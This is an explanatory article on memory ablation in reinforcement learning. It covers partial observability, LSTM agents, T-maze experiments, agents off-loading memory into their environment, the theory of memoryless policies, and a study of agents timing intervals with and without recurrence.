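# Removing memory from reinforcement learning agents to find out whether they rely on internal state or on the environment

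## Agents, memory and the question an ablation asks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and a numerical reward measures how well it did. Some tasks seem to require memory because the right action depends on information the agent received earlier and no longer receives. A trained agent that solves such a task may have stored that information internally, or it may have changed its surroundings, or its own position in them, so that what it receives when it must act already contains the answer. The reward is the same in both cases, so success alone does not show where the memory is.

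Memory ablation is one way to find out whether an agent relies on internal state or on the environment. Researchers remove the agent's internal means of carrying information forward and see whether it can still do the task. How much the experiment can establish depends on what the agent carries from moment to moment and on the other ways past information can reach it.

### The agent and its observations

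Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation from the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward and the next observation. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has received, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

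If each observation gave the complete state of the environment, an agent would not need to remember the past. A task is partially observable when the current observation does not reveal everything that matters for choosing the best action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set out the theory of such tasks in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The agent receives only an observation that depends on the state, and several states can produce the same observation. Their example is a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. Researchers use the term aliasing for cases where two situations give the same observation but require different actions.

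The simplest policy maps the current observation to an action, aₜ = π(oₜ), where oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ the action and π the policy. An agent with such a policy is memoryless (also called feedforward or reactive). Kaelbling and colleagues point out that in the office building it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing at random among several actions helps somewhat, because it raises the chance of a good choice and keeps the agent from circling forever.

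The other form of policy adds an internal state m, which the agent updates at every step and consults when it acts:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)
aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ)

Because mₜ depends on mₜ₋₁, which depends on mₜ₋₂, an observation from the start of the episode can still affect the action at the end. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula, but its update also takes the agent's action as an input.

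A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how internal state can help an agent. Four squares stand in a row, and the third is the goal. The other three look identical, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If the agent moves east and does not find the goal, it is in the first square with probability 0.10 and in the second or the fourth with probability 0.45 each. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square rises to about 0.74. An agent that keeps these probabilities as its internal state now has good reason to turn back west, while a memoryless agent has no more reason to do so than it had at the start, because its observation has not changed.

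### What a recurrent network carries forward

Few modern agents compute such probabilities explicitly. Most of those with an internal state use a recurrent neural network, which takes some of its own activity from one step as input at the next and learns through training what to keep. The best-known design is the LSTM ("long short-term memory"). Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) developed it in *Long Short-Term Memory* because earlier recurrent networks had great trouble learning to connect events many steps apart.

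An LSTM contains memory cells, each of which holds a number. In the version now in common use, the update at each step is

new content = forget gate × old content + input gate × proposed content

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at every step from its inputs and its recent activity. A cell keeps its content unchanged for as long as its forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate stays at 0. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues, 2018) observes that in practice the gates probably often sit somewhere in between. When they do, old content fades. Another gate controls when the rest of the network can read the cell. In the original design every cell starts at zero, so anything it holds later was added after the start.

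Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call the activity of a recurrent network its short-term memory and its slowly changing weights, the numbers that training adjusts, its long-term memory. Suppose that a sign at the start of an episode points left or right at random. A trained agent's weights are the same in either case, and if training has ended they stay the same throughout the episode. They can hold the general rule (if the sign pointed left, turn left), but the direction the sign pointed in this episode has to be held somewhere else. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, similarly distinguish knowledge that an agent uses within one episode from skills that it carries across episodes or environments.

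The word "memory" has several meanings in reinforcement learning, and this causes confusion. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them, and its own measure of an agent's memory capacity is proportional to the number of learnable weights. An agent can have a large memory by that measure and still have no internal state.

A network can also use the past without recurrence. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone modified the video game Pong so that the screen went blank at random on half of all steps. They compared a recurrent network that received one screen at a time with a non-recurrent network that received the last ten screens together, and found that recurrence was a workable alternative to supplying several screens at once. The non-recurrent network was not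 strictly memoryless, because its action depended on more than the current screen. The same is true of transformers, the networks behind current language models, when they take in a window of earlier observations.

### The T-maze

The usual test of whether an agent can remember information is the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. A cue at the start shows which way to turn at the end. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) described a version that later work has often copied. The agent receives the cue, a "road sign", as the code 011 or 110. Every corridor cell gives 101 and the junction gives 010 wherever the goal lies, so an agent without memory can only guess which way to turn. The correct turn gives a reward of 4, while the wrong turn and standing still each give −0.1.

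Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 cells, with ten training runs at each length, and counted a run as a success if the agent learned to turn the correct way more than 80 percent of the time. The LSTM agent succeeded in all ten runs at lengths up to 50, and less often beyond that. An older kind of recurrent network failed at much shorter lengths.

The task is still in use. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) applies it to agents that learn by copying an expert, with corridors of 5 to 80 cells, and measures how much information about the cue their internal state holds. In agents that passed the study's test, the state held at least one bit along the corridor when the cue had two possible values, and exactly two bits when it had four. After the junction it held none. In the Endless T-Maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory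 Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one corridor leads into another and each new cue cancels the last, so the agent must also discard the old cue.

If the maze's corridor is wide enough, an agent's success no longer shows that it relies on internal state. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) made the corridor wide enough for the agent to walk along its left or right side. The cue was a floor tile, grass for left and sand for right, and the agent could see only one tile around itself. They trained one agent with an LSTM and another with no memory layer. The LSTM agent reached the correct end with probability 0.996 for either cue. The agent without memory did so with probability 0.990 after grass and 0.977 after sand.

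The second agent had no internal state in which to store the cue. It walked toward the side the cue indicated, which was the direct route to the reward anyway, and from then on it needed only the nearby wall to find its way.

### Two routes from an early event to a later action

Déletang and colleagues describe the situation with a causal diagram that has two rows of points, with time running from left to right. The upper row holds the successive states of the world, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and the lower row holds the agent's internal states, m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on. Within each row, an arrow leads from each point to the next. An arrow also runs from each world state down to the internal state below it, representing the observation, and another runs from each internal state up to the next world state, representing the action.

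The cue can get from w₁ to the last action by two routes. It can enter m₁ with the first observation and travel along the lower row until the agent needs it. Or it can enter m₁ and immediately lead to an action that alters the world, as when the agent stepped toward one wall in the wide corridor. It then travels along the upper row and reaches the agent again in a late observation. Sometimes the second route does not depend on the agent's actions, because the world preserves the event by itself, as when a sign stays lit.

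A memoryless agent has no arrows joining the points of the lower row, so the internal route is gone. The route through the world remains, because it doesn't require the agent to carry anything from one step to the next.

Using the world in this way is called off-loading, and Déletang and colleagues write that one cannot distinguish it from internal memory without intervening. This is true of their LSTM agent but not of their memoryless agent, which must be off-loading because of how they built it. Halfway down the corridor, the LSTM agent was also on the side that matched the cue in more than 98 percent of runs, so it could have relied on either its position or its internal memory, and watching it succeed does not reveal which it used. Having an LSTM shows only that the agent could use internal memory. Cherepanov and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often credit an agent with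 memory because its architecture has recurrence or attention, without isolating what the memory contributes.

How readily agents off-load memory to the environment is less clear. Déletang and colleagues say that off-loading is often easier than storing information internally. However, Bakker also tested a learner with a notepad, a single bit that it could switch on and off and see in its observations, and this learner did worst of the three systems compared. The two findings are probably compatible, because walking toward the correct side is already part of reaching the reward, whereas flipping a bit brings no reward until many steps later, and the learner has to discover that it was worth doing.

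### What the environment can show

An environmental cue is anything in the current observation that gives the agent information about the past or about its progress in the task. Cues arise in different ways, which affects what an experimenter has to do to remove them.

A visible clock is available whatever the agent does. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example, the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump once for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump just before time runs out. A memoryless agent can learn this plan without counting steps internally if the observation includes the remaining time. Otherwise, it can do no better than stay put forever.

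A clock helps only with tasks that depend on time, though. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a simplified T-maze in which every observation shows the fraction of the episode that has elapsed, but the cue appears only at the first step. The paper's two feedforward agents learned nothing once the episode was longer than one step. The recurrent agent did well up to about 30 steps, the length of its training window. Success here is good evidence of internal state, because the agent's earlier actions change nothing that it later receives, so it cannot use the environment to store the cue.

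A task with several stages may seem to require memory of which stages are complete even when the scene shows this. One example is the DoorKey tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. According to Farama's documentation, the encoding of a door includes whether it is open, closed or locked. An agent that has unlocked and opened the door doesn't need to remember doing so, because it can see that the door is open whenever the door is in view.

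A trace is a cue that the agent left through its own earlier behaviour, such as its position beside one wall of the corridor. Strictly speaking, the open door also fits this description, but every successful agent has to open the door, whereas no agent has to walk on the left after grass and on the right after sand. An agent could instead walk down the middle and rely on its LSTM. Whether the position carries the cue therefore depends on which policy the agent learned, and a designer can easily overlook the trace.

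Some designers have tried to keep agents from storing information in the environment. In the T-maze of Stepleton and colleagues, the agent receives the cue in one room, then passes through a teleporter into a "limbo", where it cannot move, before it arrives in the maze. They say the limbo is meant to stop the player from using its position to record the cue. Their LSTM agent performed well with 140 frames in limbo but poorly with 280.

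### Ablation

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Here the part is the agent's internal state, which can be removed at two points.

In an ablation before training, researchers build an agent without memory, for instance by replacing the LSTM with a feedforward layer, and train it from scratch on the same task. The memoryless agent in the wide corridor is an example. In an ablation after training, they take an agent that learned the task with memory, keep its weights fixed, and disrupt its internal state while it acts. They may reset the state to zero at every step, limit it to information from the last few steps, or add noise to it. Only the agent trained without memory can learn a different strategy, because the other agent's policy is already fixed.

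Both procedures cut the lower row of the diagram but leave the route through the environment open. An experimenter can close that route only by changing the environment, for example by pushing the agent to the opposite wall before it reaches the junction.

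## When the current observation is enough

An agent can sometimes do without internal state even in a partially observable task, because the environment can preserve evidence of an earlier event until the agent has to choose. Whether the agent needs internal state depends on which situations look the same to it and whether its own behaviour can keep it out of the misleading ones.

### Aliasing

When two states are aliased, no single action is best in both. A memoryless policy must choose actions with the same probabilities in each, so it cannot always choose the best action in both.

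Many states look the same without causing problems. The corridor cells of the T-maze are indistinguishable, but the best action in each of them is to keep walking. Only the junction is aliased, because the two possible goal positions require opposite turns there.

Aliasing also does no harm if the agent never visits one of the two states. Littman's *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making* (1996) describes work by Whitehead and Lin on policies of this kind. As in off-loading, the agent acts so that its observations adequately distinguish the states it actually passes through, even if they don't distinguish others.

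### What confusing two states can cost

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) uses a two-state example to measure how much an agent loses by acting on its current observation alone. The two states look the same to the agent. Action A always leads to one state and action B to the other. The agent earns R when its action changes the state and loses R when it doesn't. It tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

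| Policy | Return | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for an agent that sees the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternate A and B (worst start) | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Choose A or B with equal probability | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the same action (best start) | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

An agent that always takes action A earns R at most once, if it starts in the other state, and then loses R on every later step. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin does better, because on average half the actions change the state. No biased coin does better in the long run. If the agent picks A with probability p, it repeats its previous action with probability p² + (1 − p)², so its average reward is −(2p − 1)²R, which reaches its maximum of zero when p = 1/2.

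Singh and colleagues concluded that the best randomised memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, and arbitrarily worse than the best policy for an agent that sees the state. These gaps have no limit simply because R has none, so the change of sign in the last column is more informative. An agent that could gain on every step loses on nearly every step because it can't tell two states apart.

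Alternating A and B loses at most once and then earns R every time. The agent does not need to see the state for this, but it does need to know whether the step is odd or even. Singh and colleagues therefore exclude the policy, on the ground that it requires a memory of elapsed time. A clock in the observation would make it memoryless. Others draw the line differently. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, call a policy memoryless if it maps the current observation to an action, but they allow a different mapping at every time step, so by their definition alternation qualifies. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a partially observable task.)

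Randomness helps in the two-state example because the agent gets another try after each mistake. It doesn't help when the agent has only one chance to choose. If the sign in a T-maze points left half the time and the agent turns left at the junction with probability p, it succeeds with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which equals one half for every p.

Singh and colleagues also showed that under aliasing there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting point, as there is when the agent sees the whole state. In the T-maze, always turning left succeeds after a left sign but fails after a right one, so the best memoryless policy can be defined only for a particular mix of starting situations.

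These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Memoryless policies often do reasonably well on the problems researchers use. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a large benchmark by Cohen and Parmentier in which a memoryless policy came within 20 percent of the best value attainable with memory in 60 percent of the problems. The same results led them to doubt the finding of several earlier studies that randomised policies usually beat deterministic ones in practice.

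### Why a good memoryless policy can be hard to find

A deterministic memoryless policy assigns one action to each observation. With 4 actions and 30 observations, there are 4³⁰ such policies, or about 10¹⁸. Evaluating one is easy because it only requires solving a system of linear equations. Finding one that performs well enough is NP-complete, as Littman proved in 1994, so in the worst case it is as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast method. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) presents this result alongside its own.

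Allowing the policy to randomise does not make the search easier. Vlassis and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for an agent that observes nothing and can only choose a fixed probability for each action. The problem is trivial if that agent must be deterministic, because it then always takes the same action and one can try each in turn. Limiting memory does help, though. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) considers whether an agent can reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as one likes. No algorithm can answer this for every task when memory is unlimited, but the question is NP-complete when the amount of memory is fixed.

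Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, estimates how good an action is from the reward that follows it and the estimated value of the next observation. Singh and colleagues show how this goes wrong with an example in which two observations both lead, without reward, to the same ambiguous observation. A reward of 2 always follows one step later if the agent came from the first observation, but not if it came from the second. A method that looks one step ahead gives the first two observations the same value, because it calculates both from the single value of the ambiguous observation.

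Littman draws a consequence that matters for ablation: even where the current observation is enough to choose the best action, learning which action that is can require information about the past. One of Littman's examples is a task with 900 states, for which Q-learning found an acceptable memoryless policy but not the best one. Methods that spread the credit for a reward over several earlier steps can do better. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* reports that one of them, Sarsa(λ), had efficiently found the best deterministic memoryless policy for several problems in the literature. (An eligibility trace is a record that the learning algorithm keeps during training, and has nothing to do with traces in the environment.)

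If a memoryless agent fails after training, the task may need internal state, or training may not have found a memoryless policy that works. Success is easier to interpret because it proves that such a policy exists.

### One lane or two

In a T-maze with a corridor one cell wide, every path to the junction ends in the same cell, so the agent cannot use its position there to record which way the sign pointed.

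Suppose instead that the corridor is two cells wide and the agent can see the wall beside it. Like the trained agents that Déletang and colleagues tested, it can then use its position to record the cue. It succeeds every time by stepping into the lane on the side the sign indicates, walking straight ahead, and turning toward the nearer wall at the junction.

The observation is still aliased, because an agent in the left lane at the junction sees the same thing whether the sign pointed left or right. But under this policy the agent is only there after a left sign, so the observation is enough to tell which way the sign pointed. Van Zuijlen and Antunes express this dependence on the policy mathematically. The probability that the environment is in state s when the agent observes o depends on how often the agent visits s, and therefore on its earlier actions.

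The arrangement is only as reliable as the lane. Suppose that each of the n steps along the corridor shifts the agent into the other lane with probability e. Let pₖ be the probability that it is in the correct lane after k steps. It will be there one step later if it is there now and does not slip, or if it is in the wrong lane and slips back:

pₖ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₖ + e(1 − pₖ)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

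pₖ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(pₖ − ½)

Each step therefore shrinks the agent's advantage over guessing by the factor 1 − 2e. It starts in the correct lane, so p₀ = 1 and its probability of success is

pₙ = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2

With e = 0.01, this is about 0.83 for n = 20 and about 0.57 for a corridor of 100 steps, which is hardly better than chance. An agent that stores the sign's direction internally is unaffected, because it can turn the correct way from either lane.

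The memoryless agent cannot correct a slip because the wrong lane looks exactly as it would if the agent had chosen it. In a corridor with four distinguishable lanes, the agent could correct most of these errors in its external state while still having no internal state. It would head for the left wall whenever it is in either of the two left lanes and for the right wall otherwise. After a single slip away from the wall, it would step back. It would have to slip twice in a row to end up on the wrong side, which happens with a probability of about 0.002 over 20 steps.

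### What off-loading requires

The lane can replace internal state because the agent can control it, it lasts, the agent can see it at the junction, and choosing it carries almost no penalty. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

A memoryless agent can use a feature of the environment to record a cue only if it can set that feature differently for different cues while the cue is still available. It can't do this in the simplified T-maze of Osband and colleagues, because its earlier actions don't affect its later observations. If a corridor is one cell wide at the cue and widens only three cells later, the agent reaches the wide part with no information about which lane to take.

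The feature must then survive until the agent needs it, including through the agent's own later actions. A doorway one cell wide halfway down the corridor would bring both lanes together and erase the difference between them. Random slips erase it gradually, at the rate given by the formula. Stepleton and colleagues designed the limbo in their maze to break this condition.

A persistent feature of the environment is useful only if the agent can observe it when choosing an action. If a designer widened the corridor of Bakker's T-maze but gave both junction cells the same code, the agent's position would still encode the sign's direction, but the agent could not tell the direction from its current observation.

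Setting the feature is worthwhile only if the agent gives up less reward to set it than it gains from it. With Bakker's rewards of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, an agent earns 1.95 on average by guessing and 4 by knowing the direction. Ignoring discounting, the agent would therefore benefit from recording the sign if doing so reduced its reward by less than 2.05.

A trace that takes little extra effort to leave may still be hard to discover. Consider an agent that always takes the left lane and always turns left. Choosing its lane by the sign gains it nothing if it still turns left at the end, and turning according to its lane gains it nothing if it is always in the same lane. It has to change both habits to improve. Its policy is a local optimum in the sense van Zuijlen and Antunes use, because no change at a single time step can improve it, and their algorithm guarantees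 only a policy of this kind. The difficulty largely disappears when stepping to one side is already part of reaching the reward.

### Measuring what internal state must hold

The two-lane corridor clearly requires no internal state. For less obvious tasks, *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* shows how to calculate the least internal state a network needs to reproduce a particular expert's behaviour exactly. The network receives the current observation as well as its own internal state. The calculation does not depend on how a policy was learned.

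The measure is the conditional entropy H(C | O), which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the internal state C once the observation O is known. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The required memory at a given step is the smallest H(C | O) that still allows the network to copy the expert throughout the episode.

The network can safely treat two histories as the same, giving them one internal state, if they end in the same observation, the expert now acts the same way after both, and they can still share a state after every next step that could follow both. The calculation starts at the last step, where only the present action matters, and works backward.

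The paper's example is a robot that sees a cue, waits, grasps an object, waits again and then places it. The cue shows which side to grasp and, independently, which of two slots to use. While the robot waits, the expert does the same thing whatever the cue was, so the current action requires no memory. The robot must still hold 2 bits because it will need both facts later. After the grasp, the side no longer matters and the requirement falls to 1 bit, then to 0 after the placement.

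A later observation can also reduce the requirement. Suppose a display will show the slot again just before the placement. Two histories that differ only in the slot will then lead to different displays. Because no next observation can follow both, the histories can share a state until then, and the robot can forget the slot and read it again. In a small task of this kind, the requirement was 1 bit before the first decision and 0 afterwards. Networks that learned to predict the expert's future actions without receiving the later observations kept 2.06 bits before the first decision and 1.29 afterwards.

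Sometimes history A can share a state with history B, and B with C, but A and C must have different states. If the three are equally likely, the network can merge B with either A or C, and the minimum is about 0.92 bit. In general, finding the exact minimum means searching over all such groupings, which is practical only for small tasks or where matching upper and lower bounds are available.

The method distinguishes hidden information from information the agent has to remember. In one robot task, an early probe revealed which of up to 512 masses an object had. The mass affected how the arm moved but never changed the expert's choice of action, so the required memory during the grasp was zero. The trained networks held at most 0.10 bit. A little information in the observation can also replace memory. When the experimenters let the observation leak the correct slot in the two-choice task,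 success rose from 0.59 to 0.96 and the share of correct slots from 0.68 to 0.98.

One limitation is that the result depends on the expert as well as the maze. In the two-lane corridor, two experts succeed every time if there are no slips, but they need different amounts of memory. One chooses its lane by the sign and turns toward the nearer wall, so it needs no memory after the first step. The other always walks in the left lane and turns the way the sign pointed, so it needs 1 bit of memory until it reaches the junction.

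When an agent can slip into the other lane, its current observation may give only part of the information it needs. Suppose an expert chooses its lane by the sign and always turns where the sign pointed, even after slipping into the other lane. With a slip probability of e = 0.01 per step, the lane leaves 0.08 bit of uncertainty about the sign after one step and 0.65 bit after 20. Internal state has to supply the missing information, so the expert relies on it more as the lane becomes less reliable.

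### The task and its story

The distinction between internal state and observation depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the task. *My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that a policy with k internal memory states is equivalent to a memoryless policy in a new task whose state includes those memory states. Designers change the task in the same way when they give the agent a memory bit such as Bakker's notepad. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a grid world where giving the agent such a bit makes a memoryless policy optimal, when none was before.

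A description of what happens in a task therefore cannot show whether the task needs memory. "The agent sees a sign, walks down a corridor and turns the way the sign pointed" accurately describes both the narrow maze, where a memoryless agent can only guess, and the wide one, where it can always succeed. Whether a task needs memory depends also on the observations and actions available to the agent, so adding one row of cells can change the answer.

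## How the strategy changes when an agent is trained without recurrence

In the wide corridor, the agent had to preserve a single fact, and it could do so by staying on the correct side. Elapsed time is harder to store in the environment because the record has to change at every step. If nothing on a screen moves, a memoryless agent receives the same observation after ten frames as after a hundred, unless it acts to change what it sees.

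In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents with and without recurrence to measure time. Both kinds learned the task, but in different ways.

### Measuring an interval and repeating it

The task comes from experiments on humans and monkeys. The agent looks at a screen in PsychLab, a simulated psychology laboratory, and its only actions are small shifts of its gaze. A trial has four stages:

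1. The agent looks at a cross in the centre of the screen, and a "Go" target appears.
2. After a short delay, a red "Ready" cue flashes.
3. After a further delay, called the sample interval, a yellow "Set" cue flashes.
4. The agent must let the same amount of time pass again before its gaze arrives at the Go target.

The production interval is the time from Set to the arrival of the gaze. On each trial, the sample interval is a random multiple of 10 frames from 10 to 100, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds at 60 frames per second. An episode ends after 300 seconds or 50 trials, whichever comes first.

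The agent earns a reward if the two intervals are close enough. Deverett and colleagues express the condition as

|tₚ − tₛ| < γₛ(α + βtₛ)

where tₛ is the sample interval and tₚ the production interval. They set α to 8 frames and β to zero, so the tolerance did not grow with the length of the interval. The factor γₛ made the task harder during the episode. It started at 2.5, which allows an error of just under 20 frames. Once the agent had earned two rewards at a particular sample interval, the factor for that interval fell to 1.5, which allows just under 12 frames, and after two more it fell to zero. Taken literally, a tolerance of zero makes any further reward at that interval impossible, so the agent had to succeed at the other intervals to earn more.

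These limits are generous enough that an agent that ignored the sample interval and always took 51 frames would earn rewards at four of the ten intervals under the looser limit and at three under the tighter one. The average production interval for each sample interval is therefore more informative than the total reward, because it shows whether the agent is measuring the sample interval at all.

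The two agents differed only in their controller, which was an LSTM in one and a feedforward layer in the other. In both, a deep image-processing network received the current frame and passed its output to the controller, which had 128 units and fed the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future reward.

The LSTM agent's production intervals matched the sample intervals almost perfectly. It also did well on intervals it had not been trained on, both between and beyond the trained values, so it had not merely memorised ten durations.

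The feedforward agent learned more slowly and was less accurate, but its production intervals still followed the sample intervals closely. The production intervals varied more from trial to trial and were biased towards the middle of the range, so they were too long after the shortest samples and too short after the longest. The agent was also worse at untrained intervals.

The feedforward and LSTM agents could have learned different solutions, so the feedforward agent's success does not show how the LSTM agent does the task. Deverett and colleagues recorded the activity of both controllers and the path of both agents' gaze to find out how each agent does it.

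### A counter inside the network

In the LSTM agent, the first principal component of the 128 memory cells' contents (the weighted combination of cells that varies most) rose steadily from Ready until Set. It then fell back to its starting value over an equal length of time.

This works because the number rises and falls at the same rate. If it starts at zero and rises by k per frame, it reaches ktₛ after a sample interval of tₛ frames. If it then falls by k per frame, it takes another tₛ frames to return to zero. The agent only has to reach the target at that moment, without identifying the interval as 30 or 70 frames. The same rule works for 35 or 110 frames, which is probably why the agent generalised so well.

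The agent's gaze revealed little about the interval while the agent was measuring it. From Ready to Set, the gaze stayed in a small region near the cross, regardless of the interval's length. After Set, it moved steadily towards the Go target and arrived at the right time.

Because of that steady movement, the position of the gaze during the second half of the trial also shows how far the agent has progressed, so the LSTM agent might use it together with the counter. The recordings show that the agent has an internal record of time, but they can't show how much its actions depend on that record.

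### A clock made of eye movements

After Ready, the feedforward agent moved its gaze along much the same path on every trial. When Set flashed, its gaze switched to another, equally regular path and followed it to the target. The longer the sample interval, the further the gaze travelled.

A simplified version shows how such movements can measure time. Imagine two horizontal lines on the screen, with the cross on the lower line and the Go target directly above it on the upper one. The agent follows these rules:

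- When Ready flashes, move one unit left along the lower line.
- Anywhere to the left of the cross on the lower line, keep moving left at one unit per frame.
- When Set flashes, step up to the upper line.
- Anywhere on the upper line, move right at one unit per frame until reaching the target.

If Set flashes after 40 frames, the gaze is 40 units to the left and takes about 40 frames to come back. Each rule depends only on what the agent sees at that moment. The gaze's distance from the cross replaces the LSTM agent's counter, increasing before Set and decreasing after it.

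Because the flashes don't last, the agent also has to tell from its gaze position which stage the trial has reached. Between Ready and Set, the only sign that Ready has flashed is that the agent is no longer looking at the cross. After Set, its gaze must be somewhere it would not have been before Set, or the agent could not tell whether to move away or come back. Separate paths away and back satisfy this requirement, but if they crossed, the agent could not tell the two stages apart at the crossing point.

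Deverett and colleagues call the strategy "autostigmergy". In research on animal behaviour, stigmergy means that individuals pass information to one another by changing their shared environment. Here the agent passes information to itself. In the terms used so far, the agent off-loads its record of time to a trace, the position of its gaze.

Activity in the feedforward controller also differed between sample intervals, though less simply than in the LSTM. This activity depends only on the current image, so any information it contains about elapsed time must have come from the image. Showing that a network's activity represents the past therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the network remembers it.

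### Why the external clock is less accurate

The feedforward agent's errors make sense if its only record of time is the position of its gaze. Its policy chooses actions partly at random, so the gaze sometimes moves more or less than usual. As with a slip in the two-lane corridor, the agent can't correct the error because it can't see it.

The intervals the agent produced varied more when the target interval was longer. If each frame adds an independent error with standard deviation s, the total error after n frames has standard deviation s√n. If the gaze instead moves slightly too fast or too slowly throughout a trial, the error is proportional to n. This second pattern, called scalar variability, is common in the timing of humans and other animals. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the study, doubted that the agent's spread grew linearly and suggested fitting a power of the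 interval. The best fit had an exponent of 0.7, between the 0.5 expected from independent errors and the 1 expected from scalar variability. The reviewer also suspected that the reward rule might have caused the growth by tolerating larger errors at longer intervals, but β was zero, so the tolerance was the same at every interval.

To explain the bias towards the middle, Deverett and colleagues used a model from research on human timing. It describes an observer who measures an interval imperfectly, estimates its true length using the measurement and the range of possible intervals, and reproduces that estimate with further error. When the measurement is uncertain, the best estimate lies closer to the middle of the range. Something similar could happen in the gaze agent. If its gaze sometimes reaches the same point after 90 frames as after 100, it must respond to both in the same way. At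 the long end of the range, the intervals it can confuse with the true one are mostly shorter, which would pull its responses towards the middle.

The model fitted the feedforward agent's data fairly well, but Deverett and colleagues acknowledge that different versions of such models can be hard to tell apart. The agent makes errors like those of humans and monkeys, which is weak evidence that it keeps time the same way.

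### What the other architectures rule out

Reducing the LSTM to 8 units or enlarging the feedforward controller to 512 had little effect, so the gap in accuracy did not come from the size of the controller. Three other recurrent designs also learned the task, two of them with some bias, so success did not require the particular gates of an LSTM.

Another agent, whose LSTM had random weights that stayed fixed during training, learned as well as the ordinary LSTM agent, so the recurrent weights did not have to learn to count. The state of a random recurrent network still changes from frame to frame after an event, and the trained layers around it can learn to interpret those changes. The result does not show that internal state is unnecessary, because the untrained LSTM still passed its state from each step to the next.

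Training normally calculated how actions affected reward over segments of 100 steps. A "10-step" version divided each segment into pieces of 10 steps, far shorter than most of the intervals. The LSTM agent still learned the task, but the feedforward agent did much worse.

The LSTM agent did not need long reward segments because its training also connected distant events by sending error signals back through its internal state. The feedforward agent had no such connection. A movement early in its path is useful only because it puts the gaze in the right place many frames later, and a short segment ends before that benefit appears. This fits Littman's point that a policy may need only the current observation even if learning that policy requires information about the past.

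*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), which later described the study, mentions an explanation that credits the feedforward agent's success to temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Such learning can help the agent discover a useful path, but during a trial the trained agent still has to work out how long ago Ready flashed from the position of its gaze.

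### The tests the study left out

Deverett and colleagues did not move the agent's gaze off its path during a trial or erase the trained LSTM's state. These omissions matter less for the feedforward agent, because it must store the elapsed time in the environment, and its regular gaze paths show where that record probably lies. Moving the gaze would have tested this explanation precisely. In the two-line example, shifting the gaze 10 units further left before Set should make the production interval 10 frames longer.

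The same tests could have changed the conclusion about the LSTM agent. If it relied only on its counter, moving its gaze early in the trial should barely affect when it responds, while resetting the counter should ruin its timing. If it also used its gaze after Set, moving its gaze then would change the response. The only later evidence of this kind comes from a different timing agent, which kept time on a blank video (*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, 2025).

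The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the spread proposed another control: require the agent to keep looking near the cross until Set. The reviewer expected the feedforward agent to fail almost completely and the LSTM agent to be unaffected. The researchers tried this, but neither kind of agent learned the task under the rule. Agents trained without the rule could not keep their gaze still when it was applied at test time. The control therefore did not distinguish the two strategies.

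Another reviewer pointed out that moving the target would defeat the gaze strategy, which depends on a particular layout of the screen.

### Animals that move while they wait

Deverett and colleagues compare the feedforward agent to rats that learned to time an interval by filling it with a regular sequence of movements. On this view, the rats keep time partly through their movements. Alternatively, a clock in the brain could control both the movements and the response, in which case the movements would not contribute to the timing.

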